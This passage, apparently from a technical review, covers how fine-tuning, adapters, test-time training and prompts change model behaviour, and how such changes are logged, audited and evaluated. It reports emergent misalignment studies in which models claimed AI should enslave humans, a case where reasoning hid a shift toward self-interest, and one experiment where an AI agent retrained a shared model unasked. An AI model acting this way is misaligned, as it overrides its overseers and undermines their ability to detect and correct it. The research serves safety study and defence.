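A reset protects later cases in the same way, but not the current one, because the model answers with the updated weights, θ′, before the reset. For example, test-time training made Llama 3.1 8B worse at evaluating Boolean expressions. Restoring the weights afterwards doesn't correct the wrong answers, or recover a file that an agent has deleted.

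Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, as Kaplan (2026) found in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Temporary test-time updates can also weaken them, as Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) found in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*.

### Emergent misalignment

In the best-known case of such a side effect, Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. They first reported the experiment in 2025 and describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to ordinary questions. For example, it praised Nazi ideology and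 claimed that AI should enslave humans.

On a selected set of questions, another model judged 20% of the answers to be *misaligned*, meaning harmful or malicious. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this *emergent misalignment*.

Betley and colleagues also trained three kinds of comparison model. Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, so training on code was not enough to cause the effect. Models trained to comply with harmful requests didn't show the same pattern either. The third kind trained on the same insecure code, but with users requesting it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. These models also seemed normal, which led the researchers to suggest that the intent implied by the training examples matters as well as their content.

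That last result depends on how the model is tested. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching examples and found almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When they put the questions in a similar classroom setting, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned.

The effect was small in some models. Betley and colleagues found that it was nearly absent in weaker models, and Kaplan cites a test of nine open models in which training on insecure code raised the rate only from 0.07% to 0.68%. But a model that changes little after training on one dataset may change more after training on another. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on several sets of subtly harmful answers. The model gave misaligned answers to general questions 4% of the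 time after training on insecure code, but 20–26% after training on bad medical, legal or security advice.

### Small adapters

Emergent misalignment doesn't require a large weight change. Betley and colleagues cite studies that produced it with a single rank-1 LoRA adapter. Gröger and colleagues found that LoRA moves a model's internal vectors in nearly the same direction for every input, which may help explain how such a small adapter can affect answers to unrelated questions.

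In one experiment, smaller adapters had worse side effects. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that broad misalignment in Qwen2.5-32B was highest at adapter rank 1 and fell close to zero at rank 64, possibly because a general tendency to cause harm is easier to learn than a rule that applies only to code. Kaczér and colleagues cite research showing that broad misalignment takes a smaller weight change than narrow misalignment.

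The experiment used one learning rate and one random seed, and the rank-64 adapters also learned the training data better, so rank may not be the cause. Models with 7 and 14 billion weights had low rates of misalignment at every rank. Kaplan also cites the opposite result, in which misalignment grew with adapter size in a model that handles images and text.

### Competing explanations

One explanation is that the training strengthens a harmful character, or *persona*, that the model learned from its original training text. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for such personas in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many simpler features. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened a feature they call the "toxic persona". Adding this feature to the original model's activations made the model misaligned,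 and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed their misalignment.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Adding a single feature raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62%. They searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

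Another explanation, that fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training, is at most partial. Wang and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o without safety training also became broadly misaligned, and Betley and colleagues found the same effect in a model that had received no training after pretraining.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from the training data. Li and colleagues ran 822 questions through models before fine-tuning and measured how far each question's activations were from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, questions closer to the training data received more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. This figure probably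 overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single question, because they averaged scores over groups of questions and reported the layer with the strongest correlation. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, that activations before narrow training could predict how aligned the answers would be after it.

Li and colleagues use two further tests to dispute the persona account. First, they instructed ordinary models to act evil and found almost no average correlation between distance and harmfulness (−0.08). But the correlation ranged from −0.66 to +0.69 across the four models, so one of them showed the pattern. Second, they looked for a single direction in the activations that would account for misalignment in every model. In a model trained on bad medical advice, 4.5% of answers were misaligned. Removing that model's own misalignment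 direction reduced the rate to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%.

These results are evidence against one universal direction, but training could still strengthen a persona that appears mainly on inputs resembling the training data. Distance from the training data helps predict where harmful answers will appear, but it doesn't explain why training on insecure code leads to malice rather than carelessness.

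### Harmful examples in the prompt

Examples in a prompt can produce a similar effect in some models without changing the weights. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models eight examples of risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice, then asked them general questions. A Gemini model gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time when the prompt presented the advice as reference documents, and 30 to 32 percentage points more often when it presented the same advice as the assistant's answers.

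Liu and colleagues then removed every question related to money, physical risk, medicine or law-breaking. The Gemini model still gave misaligned answers 28.6% of the time with the financial examples, so it was not just applying bad financial advice to similar questions. The effect was smaller in Grok 4.1, at 10.9 points for financial advice, and absent in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5. In tests that explicitly asked the model to continue the harmful pattern, a system message identifying the examples as untrusted evidence reduced misaligned answers from 40–56% to zero.

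### Measuring small shifts

Small changes in behaviour are hard to distinguish from chance because a model gives different answers each time. Kaplan calculates that a study would need about 4,000 independent answers from each version of a model to reliably detect a rise in the rate of misaligned answers from 0.4% to 0.9%.

Kaplan therefore designed a test that measures its own precision. It has 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether the model would decline access it doesn't need, and 30 about accepting human oversight. Each question appears in six paraphrases, so that the result doesn't depend on one wording. Paraphrases tend to get similar answers, so the analysis counts all six as one question when it calculates the margin of error. Another 35 items are harmful requests that the model should refuse. A separate model, Llama-3.3-70B, classifies the answers.

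Kaplan first compared each version of a model with itself by having it answer all the questions twice, so the true difference between the two sets of answers was zero. On self-interest, the measured difference was typically about 3 points. It was statistically significant in 2 of 40 comparisons, as expected by chance.

To create shifts of different sizes, Kaplan then trained rank-16 LoRA adapters for Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 medical questions, replacing a chosen share of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones. Kaplan trained the comparison model only on correct answers, to separate the effect of the harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning.

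With 30 questions, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of about 3 points in self-interest when Qwen reasoned before answering. Without reasoning, and for Llama, the answers varied more, and the smallest shift it could detect this reliably was about 6.5 to 11 points. Detecting shifts half as large would take four times as many questions. A more accurate classifier would help little, because most of the noise came from the models' answers.

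An overall score can also obscure a shift in one kind of behaviour. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, training only on harmful advice lowered the overall score by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but the score for self-interest fell by about 18 points.

### A shift that reasoning concealed

Qwen3.5-9B can answer with or without reasoning first, and this setting changed the results dramatically. The table shows the change in the share of acceptable answers about self-interest, in percentage points, compared with the model trained on correct advice:

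| Harmful share of training data | Qwen with reasoning | Qwen without reasoning | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | Not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | Not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

At 75%, Qwen seemed unaffected when it reasoned, but the same weights scored 30 points lower without reasoning. On new medical questions, this version gave harmful advice 2% of the time with reasoning and 42% without it. A measure of its internal activations associated with power-seeking had also moved 71% as far as it did in the model trained only on harmful advice.

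The reasoning text didn't suggest that the model was deliberately concealing harmful aims. Kaplan found misaligned reasoning followed by an acceptable answer in less than 2% of replies. Even 256 tokens of reasoning, often cut off before the end, reduced the shift at 75% from 21 points to 5. Meaningless filler of the same length seemed to have a smaller effect, but most of those differences were not significant.

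Kaplan suggests that the adapters mainly changed direct answers because the training examples contained no reasoning. Reasoning may also give the model's original safety training more influence. Reasoning also raises every version's score to near the maximum, which leaves less room for differences, but this effect is too small to account for all 30 points.

The table may overstate how complete the concealment was. In the main tests, Kaplan discarded replies that ran out of tokens and asked again. When the software instead cut off reasoning at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, a shift of about 4 points appeared at 75%.

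Kaplan also put 100 harmful medical answers in the prompt of the unmodified Qwen model and found no shift in self-interest; a shift larger than 2.5 points is unlikely. The model always reasoned before answering in that test, so the result doesn't show whether the examples would have affected direct answers.

The study covers only two small models, and Kaplan caused the shifts deliberately. It doesn't show how often ordinary fine-tuning has such effects, or whether reasoning also conceals them in larger models. But operators often shorten or turn off reasoning to save money, so a model that passes a test with reasoning may behave worse once deployed.

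### Reducing side effects

Stopping training early is unlikely to prevent emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues tracked a model during training and found no clear point at which it had learned the task but not the wider misbehaviour.

Kaczér and colleagues compared several changes to the training itself. One adds a penalty to the loss that grows with the KL divergence between the model's output probabilities and the original model's. Another adds a "persona vector" for evil behaviour to the activations during training and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the harmful tendency, training puts less of it into the weights.

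The third approach mixes in general training examples equal to 5% of the original dataset. Kaczér and colleagues tried random examples and examples selected because misaligned models predicted them much less well than an aligned model did. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions from Qwen2.5-7B:

| Protection | Insecure code | Legal advice | Medical advice | Security advice |
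|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 25.3 | 19.8 | 26.3 |
| KL penalty | 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Persona vector | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Random general examples | 0.6 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Selected general examples | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

On average, the selected examples reduced misalignment by 94%, and the persona vector reduced it by 97%. Each score comes from a single training run, so small differences between the methods may not be reliable.

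The constraints on the update can also block useful learning. Kaczér and colleagues trained models on arithmetic in which the usual symbols had new meanings. Accuracy reached 30–38% with ordinary fine-tuning but only 0–1% with the KL penalty. The selected examples did not reduce learning on this task. The KL penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, so it may block learning only when the task contradicts what the model already knows. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without the persona vector, but stayed at 66% with a weak vector and fell to 38% with a strong one.

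Harmless examples can also help after a model has become misaligned. Wang and colleagues found that training on 200 of them removed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, as measured by their tests.

Mixing harmless data into a harmful training set can still leave misbehaviour that appears only in certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Fewer than 0.4% of answers to standard questions were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. But when the prompt asked for answers in a code-like format, 22.3% were misaligned, even though insecure code made up only 20% of the mixture. In another mixture, 20% of the examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model trained on it gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored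 on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Further training on harmless data made the problem much smaller. After training on 10,000 helpful conversations, the insecure-code model gave misaligned answers to 0.1% of standard questions and about 0.4% of questions in the code-like format.

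## Oversight: what can be inspected, approved and undone

The model trained on fish recipes gave harmful answers only in a narrow setting, so the first sign of such a problem might be a single user's complaint. To investigate it, a reviewer would need the exact weights and text that produced the answer. How easy they are to recover depends on the method:

| What changed | What a reviewer can read | What to log to reproduce an answer | Who can change it | How to undo it |
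|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt text | The instructions themselves | The whole context as the model received it | Anyone who can edit the prompt or the software that assembles it | Restore the old text |
| Separate adapter | Which matrices it changes and by how much, but not what it does | The context and the adapter's version | Whoever can train adapters or load them on the server | Unload the adapter |
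| Merged adapter | The merged weights, and the change itself if the operator kept the base model | The context and the version of the merged weights | Whoever can replace the served model | Load a saved copy of the base model |
| Temporary weights | Nothing after the reset, unless the system saved them | The context, plus the updated weights or everything needed to repeat the training | The system, using data from whoever brought the case | Reset the weights |
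| Stream of checkpoints (saved versions of the weights) | Every version that the operator kept | The context and the version that answered | The training system, often using data from many users | Load an earlier version |

In every case, the log should also record the base model's version, the sampling settings and the random seed. Even then, the model may not reproduce the answer exactly, because rounding can depend on the hardware and on which other requests the server handled in the same batch.

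### Records and reversal

A prompt is the easiest of the three to read, but the file a company reviews may be only part of what the model receives. Software can add retrieved documents, saved notes and tool descriptions, so the log has to record the final text sent to the model.

If the adapter is stored separately, a reviewer can ask the same questions with it on and off and compare the answers. If it has been merged into the model, the reviewer can still make this comparison if the operator kept the base model. If the operator kept neither the base model nor the adapter, the reviewer can test the merged model but can't tell which behaviour came from the fine-tuning.

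Temporary weights are the hardest to record. A rank-128 adapter for a model with 8 billion weights takes up about 0.7 GB, so saving one for each of a million cases a day would take 700 TB daily. Logging the training data, its order and the training settings takes less storage, and the operator can then repeat the training if someone questions an answer. But these records can be sensitive. Tent adjusts a model to a whole batch of pictures, so reproducing one person's result may require keeping other people's pictures.

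Storing checkpoints is more manageable. At Cursor's pace of one every five hours, a year of checkpoints for an 8-billion-weight model would take about 28 TB. Loading an old checkpoint removes everything the model has learned since, including improvements. Subtracting a single bad update doesn't fully undo it, because later updates started from weights that included it. In the one-weight model, two steps moved w from 2 to 2.1 and then to 2.19. Subtracting the first step's 0.1 leaves 2.09, but a model that had taken only the second step, starting from 2, would have reached 2.1.

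Access to the training system also matters. In an experiment by the security company Irregular, an AI agent retrained a shared model without being asked to.

### Grok's system prompt

Readable text can still reach every user without proper review. Elon Musk's company xAI had three such incidents in 2025 with Grok, its chatbot on the social network X.

In February, an xAI employee added an instruction to Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin as saying that the employee had not asked anyone to confirm the change. Users noticed the instruction because they could read the system prompt, and xAI then removed the instruction. Babuschkin argued that the system was working as it should, but users found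 the instruction only after it had gone live.

On May 14, someone changed the prompt for Grok's replies on X. Users who asked about baseball, video games or a streaming service received comments about "white genocide" in South Africa (Newsday, 2025). xAI said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its review process for prompts. It promised to prevent unreviewed edits, publish its prompts on GitHub and monitor Grok's answers around the clock (full statement in VentureBeat, *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*).

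Publishing the prompts did not prevent the next incident. On July 7, an update to other code brought a set of old instructions back into use. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the update was live for 16 hours, during which Grok posted antisemitic material. xAI traced the behaviour to three lines of the prompt by experimentally removing parts of it, according to an explanation from the Grok account that Willison (2025) reproduced. One line told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line was missing from the prompt history xAI had published. xAI updated that history by hand, so outsiders who checked it could not have found the line.

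In the July investigation, xAI could identify the sentences responsible within days because it could remove a sentence and run the model again. This is one advantage of text over an adapter, whose numbers have no readable units like sentences.

### Why approval doesn't carry over to an updated model

A weight update can also undermine earlier tests, because two models that behave identically before an update may behave differently after it. For example, if two networks each compute w₁w₂x from an input x, one with weights (2, 2) and the other with weights (4, 1), both output 4x, so no test of their outputs can distinguish them.

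Each network is now trained for one gradient step towards an output of 5 for x = 1, using half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.1. The output is 1 too low, so each weight rises by 0.1 times the other weight. The first network's weights become (2.2, 2.2), and it outputs 4.84. The second network's weights become (4.1, 1.4), and it outputs 5.74. A network with the weights (40, 0.1) also outputs 4x at first, but the same step raises its output to about 164.

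*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz et al., 2026) proves a general version of this result. Under mild conditions, for any set of forbidden answers and any update data, a model that gives none of those answers may give one after a single gradient step, and no amount of testing its inputs and outputs before the update can rule this out.

The theorem shows that such models can exist, but Bakman and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training produces them. The ordinary models they tested were fairly stable after one step on harmless data. Llama-3.2-3B safely answered 97.5% of the harmful requests in the AdvBench test before the step and 97.3–98.7% afterwards, depending on the data. Mistral-7B started at 85.2% and ended between 78.6% and 85.1%.

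The theorem also applies only to tests run before the update. An operator can update a copy of the model and test the copy before release, as Cursor does. Test-time training rarely leaves time for this, because it produces new weights for each case and immediately uses them to answer it. A reviewer can approve the procedure in advance, including the loss, the weights that may change and the number of steps, but not every set of weights it will produce.

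### Certifying a range of updates

Another approach restricts updates so that every permitted result is acceptable. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) calculates a range for each weight within which the model is guaranteed to keep a chosen level of performance on an earlier task. If an update moves a weight outside its range, the system sets that weight to the nearest permitted value. The guarantee holds for any training method and any data, even data chosen by an attacker.

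For example, suppose both small networks must keep their output for x = 1 between 3.5 and 4.5. The first network meets this requirement if both of its weights stay between 1.88 and 2.12, because the lowest possible product is 3.53 and the highest is 4.49. The training step moves both weights to 2.2, so the system reduces them to 2.12. The second network meets the requirement if its first weight stays between 3.9 and 4.1 and its second between 0.9 and 1.09. The training step moves the second weight to 1.4, so the system reduces it to 1.09. The final outputs, 4.49 and 4.47, are both within the required range, but neither network can reach the new target of 5 because it is outside that range.

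The method passes the ranges through the network layer by layer and assumes the worst values at each layer, even when those values can't occur together, so its bounds get looser as networks get deeper and wider. To keep the guarantee, the method may have to narrow the ranges in the early layers so much that those layers are effectively frozen.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues have therefore shown only a limited use with language models, in which they kept the models frozen and certified a single linear layer that classified hate speech or sentiment from the models' outputs. Certifying that a chatbot will keep refusing harmful requests would be much harder.

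The guarantee also depends on a sample of test cases. For a score between 0 and 1, the allowance for sampling error is

√(ln(1/β) / 2N),

where N is the number of test cases and β is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong. With 1,000 cases and β = 0.01, it is about 5 percentage points. The guarantee covers only the chosen score, so other behaviour can still change.

The method is more useful when some data from the next task is available in advance. In one test, a network had to learn new handwritten digits while keeping its weights within ranges calculated for the digits it already knew. Its average accuracy on the new digits was 20% with the basic method and 39% with the best version that used no data from the new task. When the researchers used some data from the new task to decide which weights could move, average accuracy rose to 73%, although results varied widely between runs.

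### Rules for changes planned in advance

Medical regulators already allow developers to plan changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a *predetermined change control plan* together with an AI-enabled device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new marketing submission for each one. The FDA's guidance of August 2025 recommends that a plan have three parts:

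- The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
- The *modification protocol* explains how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It also sets the criteria that an update must meet.
- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together, and explains how the manufacturer will limit the risks.

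The protocol can therefore require a test of every updated model, which addresses the problem in the two-weight example. But a manufacturer can use the plan only for changes the FDA authorised.

The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. A provider must assess whether a system meets the law's requirements before selling it, and again after a *substantial modification*, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider set out in the first assessment and the technical documentation don't count as substantial modifications. Providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems carry out the assessment themselves, without the outside review that the FDA's process involves.

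These rules do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply to stand-alone systems from December 2, 2027, and to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028. The EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). Until the office publishes them, it is unclear how detailed a plan for future changes has to be.

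### The one-third compute test

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under a separate part of the Act. A company that modifies another company's model can become legally responsible as its provider. In its guidelines, the European Commission treats this as exceptional. Its indicative threshold is a modification that takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. A company above the threshold has to document only its own changes and new training data. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

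The threshold is a poor guide to changes in behaviour. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens. For a model of fixed size, computation is roughly proportional to the number of training tokens, so a modification would need about 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. In Kaplan's study, training this model on 6,000 questions and answers containing harmful medical advice shifted its answers about self-interest. If each had 500 tokens, one pass through the data used 3 million tokens, less than a millionth of the threshold. The changes to Grok's prompt required no training.

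The test spares small developers the work of documenting a model they did not build, but regulators can't use it to decide which modified models need new safety tests. The rule on substantial modification suits that purpose better because it depends on a change's effects and has no compute threshold. It could cover a prompt edit, but only in a high-risk system.

### Audits that expire

A company that buys access to a model may not know when the provider changes it. This matters for rules such as New York City's, which requires independent bias audits of AI hiring tools and accepts each result for up to a year. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, argues that such audits can become outdated much sooner.

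Facchini asked models from five providers to decide whether to invest in a start-up and how much, varying the founder's name and university but keeping the pitch the same. The study used 248,400 requests, sent in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026.

Of the four models that Facchini tested in 2025, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available a year later under the same name and through the same service. Its overall pattern of bias had changed, even with identical prompts. Its preference for founders from elite universities had fallen from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and its preference for French names over White American ones from 0.30 to zero. A joint test of nine such effects was statistically significant, but no single change was significant under the study's strictest analysis.

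The evidence for a hidden change in GPT-4.1 is suggestive but limited. GPT-4.1 gave a similar result for elite universities when Facchini repeated the test five weeks later, so random variation is a less likely explanation. But the 2025 data doesn't include the model version behind each response, so the study can't show whether OpenAI had replaced the model or changed how it ran. The preference for elite universities in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 also rose from 0.71 to 0.88 within five weeks, and Facchini could not tell whether this was a lasting change or noise.

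The disappearance of the other three models is stronger evidence that audits go out of date, because an audit of a retired model can't describe its replacement. Every model in the study favoured elite universities, but the successors did so in different ways. Among founders who received funding, those from elite universities got €30,435 more on average than the others with DeepSeek's older model, and €9,403 more with its successor. But the gap in the chance of receiving any funding grew from 7 to 33 percentage points, so an audit that measured only the amounts would have recorded an improvement.

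Customers may get little warning of these changes. The providers' documented notice periods ranged from none to six months, and no contract that Facchini examined guaranteed that a model would stay the same. OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice before retiring a model, although their general policies specified six. On October 8, 2026, Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, a change it disclosed in a changelog.

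A record of the weights may not be enough either. In July 2026, Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 with the same weights but a new safety filter. A useful log therefore also has to cover the filters and other software around the model.

Facchini recommends that every response identify the model version that produced it, and that a redirect, a retirement notice or a changed version trigger a new audit. A customer can also regularly repeat a fixed set of test questions, which may reveal unannounced changes. An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware has fewer of these problems, because it decides when the model changes.

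## What evidence shows that an adaptation helps

A fixed set of test questions can show that a model's answers have changed. It is harder to show that an adaptation improved them, because the result depends on chance and on what the developer compares the adapted model with.

### What the adapted model has to beat

An adapted model should do better than the same model without the adaptation. It should also do better than a simpler method given the same data and computation, or the developer might as well use that one.

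Suppose a law firm trains an adapter on a thousand old contract summaries, and its lawyers accept 80% of the adapted model's summaries and 60% of the original model's. This comparison is weak because the original model never had access to the thousand summaries. A fairer test would compare the adapted model with the original model when the original's prompt includes the few old summaries most similar to each new contract. If the lawyers accept 79% of the summaries produced that way, the adapter's main advantage is that it keeps prompts short.

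A matched budget should include labelled examples, training, the search for a good prompt and any extra computation during use. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) compares prompt optimisers under the same limit of 250 calls, with three random seeds and 35 combinations of model and benchmark. But every optimiser started from the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", which was also the unoptimised baseline. The comparison can therefore show which optimiser uses 250 calls best, but not whether any of them beats a prompt that a competent person wrote in ten minutes.

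Both comparisons need a *held-out test*, which consists of items that the developer used neither to make the adaptation nor to choose it.

### Controls for each method

One wording of a prompt can do well by luck, so a developer should test several wordings of both the old and new prompts, and several orders of any examples, as Upasani and colleagues did.

With test-time training, the main danger is scoring the model on answers it has already trained on. In the one-weight model, reporting the loss of 0.405 measured after the gradient step would give the model credit for predicting a number it had just seen. A system may train on a case's input before answering, but it has to record its prediction before it trains on the correct answer. Saka followed this rule in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*.

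A study should also state whether the weights reset after each case. If they don't, each score depends on the cases that came before, so the developer should test streams of cases in several orders, including the order in which cases arrive in practice. The streams have to be long, because a collapse may come late. Results within a stream aren't independent, so ten streams of 1,000 cases are closer to ten tests of the updating process than to 10,000.

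For PEFT, the developer should repeat the training with several random seeds and compare the result with a well-tuned prompt. The developer should also tune the learning rate equally carefully for every method in the comparison. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, reviewed 64 papers on improved versions of LoRA and found that 46 used a fixed learning rate. When they searched for the best learning rate for ordinary LoRA and for each of nine variants, the best scores were all within 1–2% of one another. On one small model trained for mathematics, the ten methods scored within 0.84 points of one another, although one variant's best learning rate was a tenth of ordinary LoRA's.

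*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) shows how a poorly chosen learning rate can create a large false gain. At a very low learning rate, a variant called LoRA-GA scored 64.1% on school mathematics, while ordinary LoRA scored 52.8%. Across the full range of learning rates, ordinary LoRA had a higher best score than most of the variants.

### A paired test

Suppose a developer runs the original and adapted models on the same 200 questions. The adaptation fixes 20 wrong answers but breaks 10 right ones, for a net gain of 10 correct answers, or 5 percentage points in accuracy.

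The other 170 questions don't help decide which model is better, because both models got them right or both got them wrong. If the adaptation had no effect, each of the 30 changed answers would be equally likely to be a fix or a break, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10, in either direction, would be about 0.10. This chance is the *p-value*. Because it is calculated by assuming the adaptation has no effect, it is not the probability that the adaptation has no effect.

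Now suppose the developer uses 400 questions, and the adaptation fixes 40 answers and breaks 20. The gain is still 5 points, but p is about 0.01:

| Questions | Fixed | Broken | Gain | p | Approximate 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 10 | 5 points | 0.10 | −0.3 to 10.3 points |
| 400 | 40 | 20 | 5 points | 0.01 | 1.2 to 8.8 points |

The p-value depends on whether the test pairs the two answers to each question, and on how many answers changed. If the scores on 200 questions were 60% before adaptation and 65% after, a test that treated them as coming from separate sets of questions would give a p-value of about 0.30. If the adaptation produced that 5-point gain by fixing 12 answers and breaking 2, a paired test would give a p-value of about 0.01.

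Hardware and batch size can affect a model's accuracy even when its weights stay the same, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The developer should therefore rerun the original model on the same system as the adapted one, and can measure the noise by comparing the original model with itself, as Kaplan did. Messing (2026), cited by Kaplan, found that typical language-model evaluations report standard errors that are 40–60% too small.

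Even if the gain is significant, the 10 broken answers may matter more than the 20 fixed ones. If the adaptation tidied the formatting of 20 summaries but left a liability clause out of 10 others, the firm is worse off. Reading the broken answers may also show that most involve one type of contract, which the firm could send to the original model instead. The fixed answers need reading too, because some may count as fixed only because a scoring program can now find the answer.

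### The best of many attempts

A paired test assumes that the developer planned one comparison, but in prompt optimisation the developer compares dozens of prompts and keeps the one that scores highest. Suppose someone tests 20 new prompts on 200 questions, each prompt changes 30 answers, and none is really better than the original. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will appear to beat the original by about 5 percentage points on average.

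*Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (Marchenko and Somov, 2026) measured this effect with real prompts. One task was to detect toxic comments that mention various identity groups. The score was a model's accuracy on the group where it did worst, averaged over toxic and harmless comments. The best of 36 prompts from optimisers and simple hand edits raised the score by 1.9 points.

To find out what chance alone would produce, they drew 4,000 random resamples of the test comments and calculated every prompt's gain in each one. They then subtracted each prompt's observed gain, so that on average no prompt beat the original, and recorded the largest remaining gain in each resample. These largest gains averaged 2.7 points. The winning prompt had gained less than that, so it did worse than expected for the best of 36 useless prompts. On another task, spotting contradictions between sentences, the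 best gain exceeded what chance would produce.

A score for the worst group can also hide progress. One prompt raised accuracy on Amharic, the weakest of six languages, by 6.1 points, but the worst-group score rose by only 2.4 points because German became the weakest. Reporting each group's score separately avoids this problem, though scores for small groups are noisy.

Four prompts significantly improved results for the weakest group on Gemma 3 12B, the model used to find them. When Marchenko and Somov ran the same prompts on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B, none of the improvements held up on either model, and one prompt made both perform significantly worse. A prompt therefore needs a new test whenever the model changes.

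### Gains from random rewards

Reinforcement learning is supposed to work because it rewards correct answers. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced the rewards with coin tosses. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on MATH-500, where it had scored 49.4%:

| Reward for | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 points |
| The model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
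| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Nothing (random rewards) | 21.4 points |
| An answer in the required format | 13.8 points |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the training must have drawn out something the model could already do. Shao and colleagues point to the Python code it often wrote as part of its reasoning, even though it couldn't run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training on any of the uninformative rewards, about 90% or more of its answers contained code.

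"Spurious Rewards" attributes the effect of random rewards to a safeguard in the training method, GRPO. The safeguard stops training from encouraging a token once its probability has risen by a set proportion. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 reaches it at 0.6, but a token at 0.85 never reaches it because 1.02 is above the maximum probability of 1. Training with random rewards can therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Without the safeguard, random rewards gave no consistent gain.

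A prompt could produce much of the same gain. When Shao and colleagues made the model begin every answer with a sentence about using Python, its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4% with no training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the same researchers, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the score by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt.

The gains from uninformative rewards mostly did not appear in Llama and OLMo models. The gains from TTRL, the test-time method that trains on majority votes, also did not transfer reliably from Qwen to other model families.

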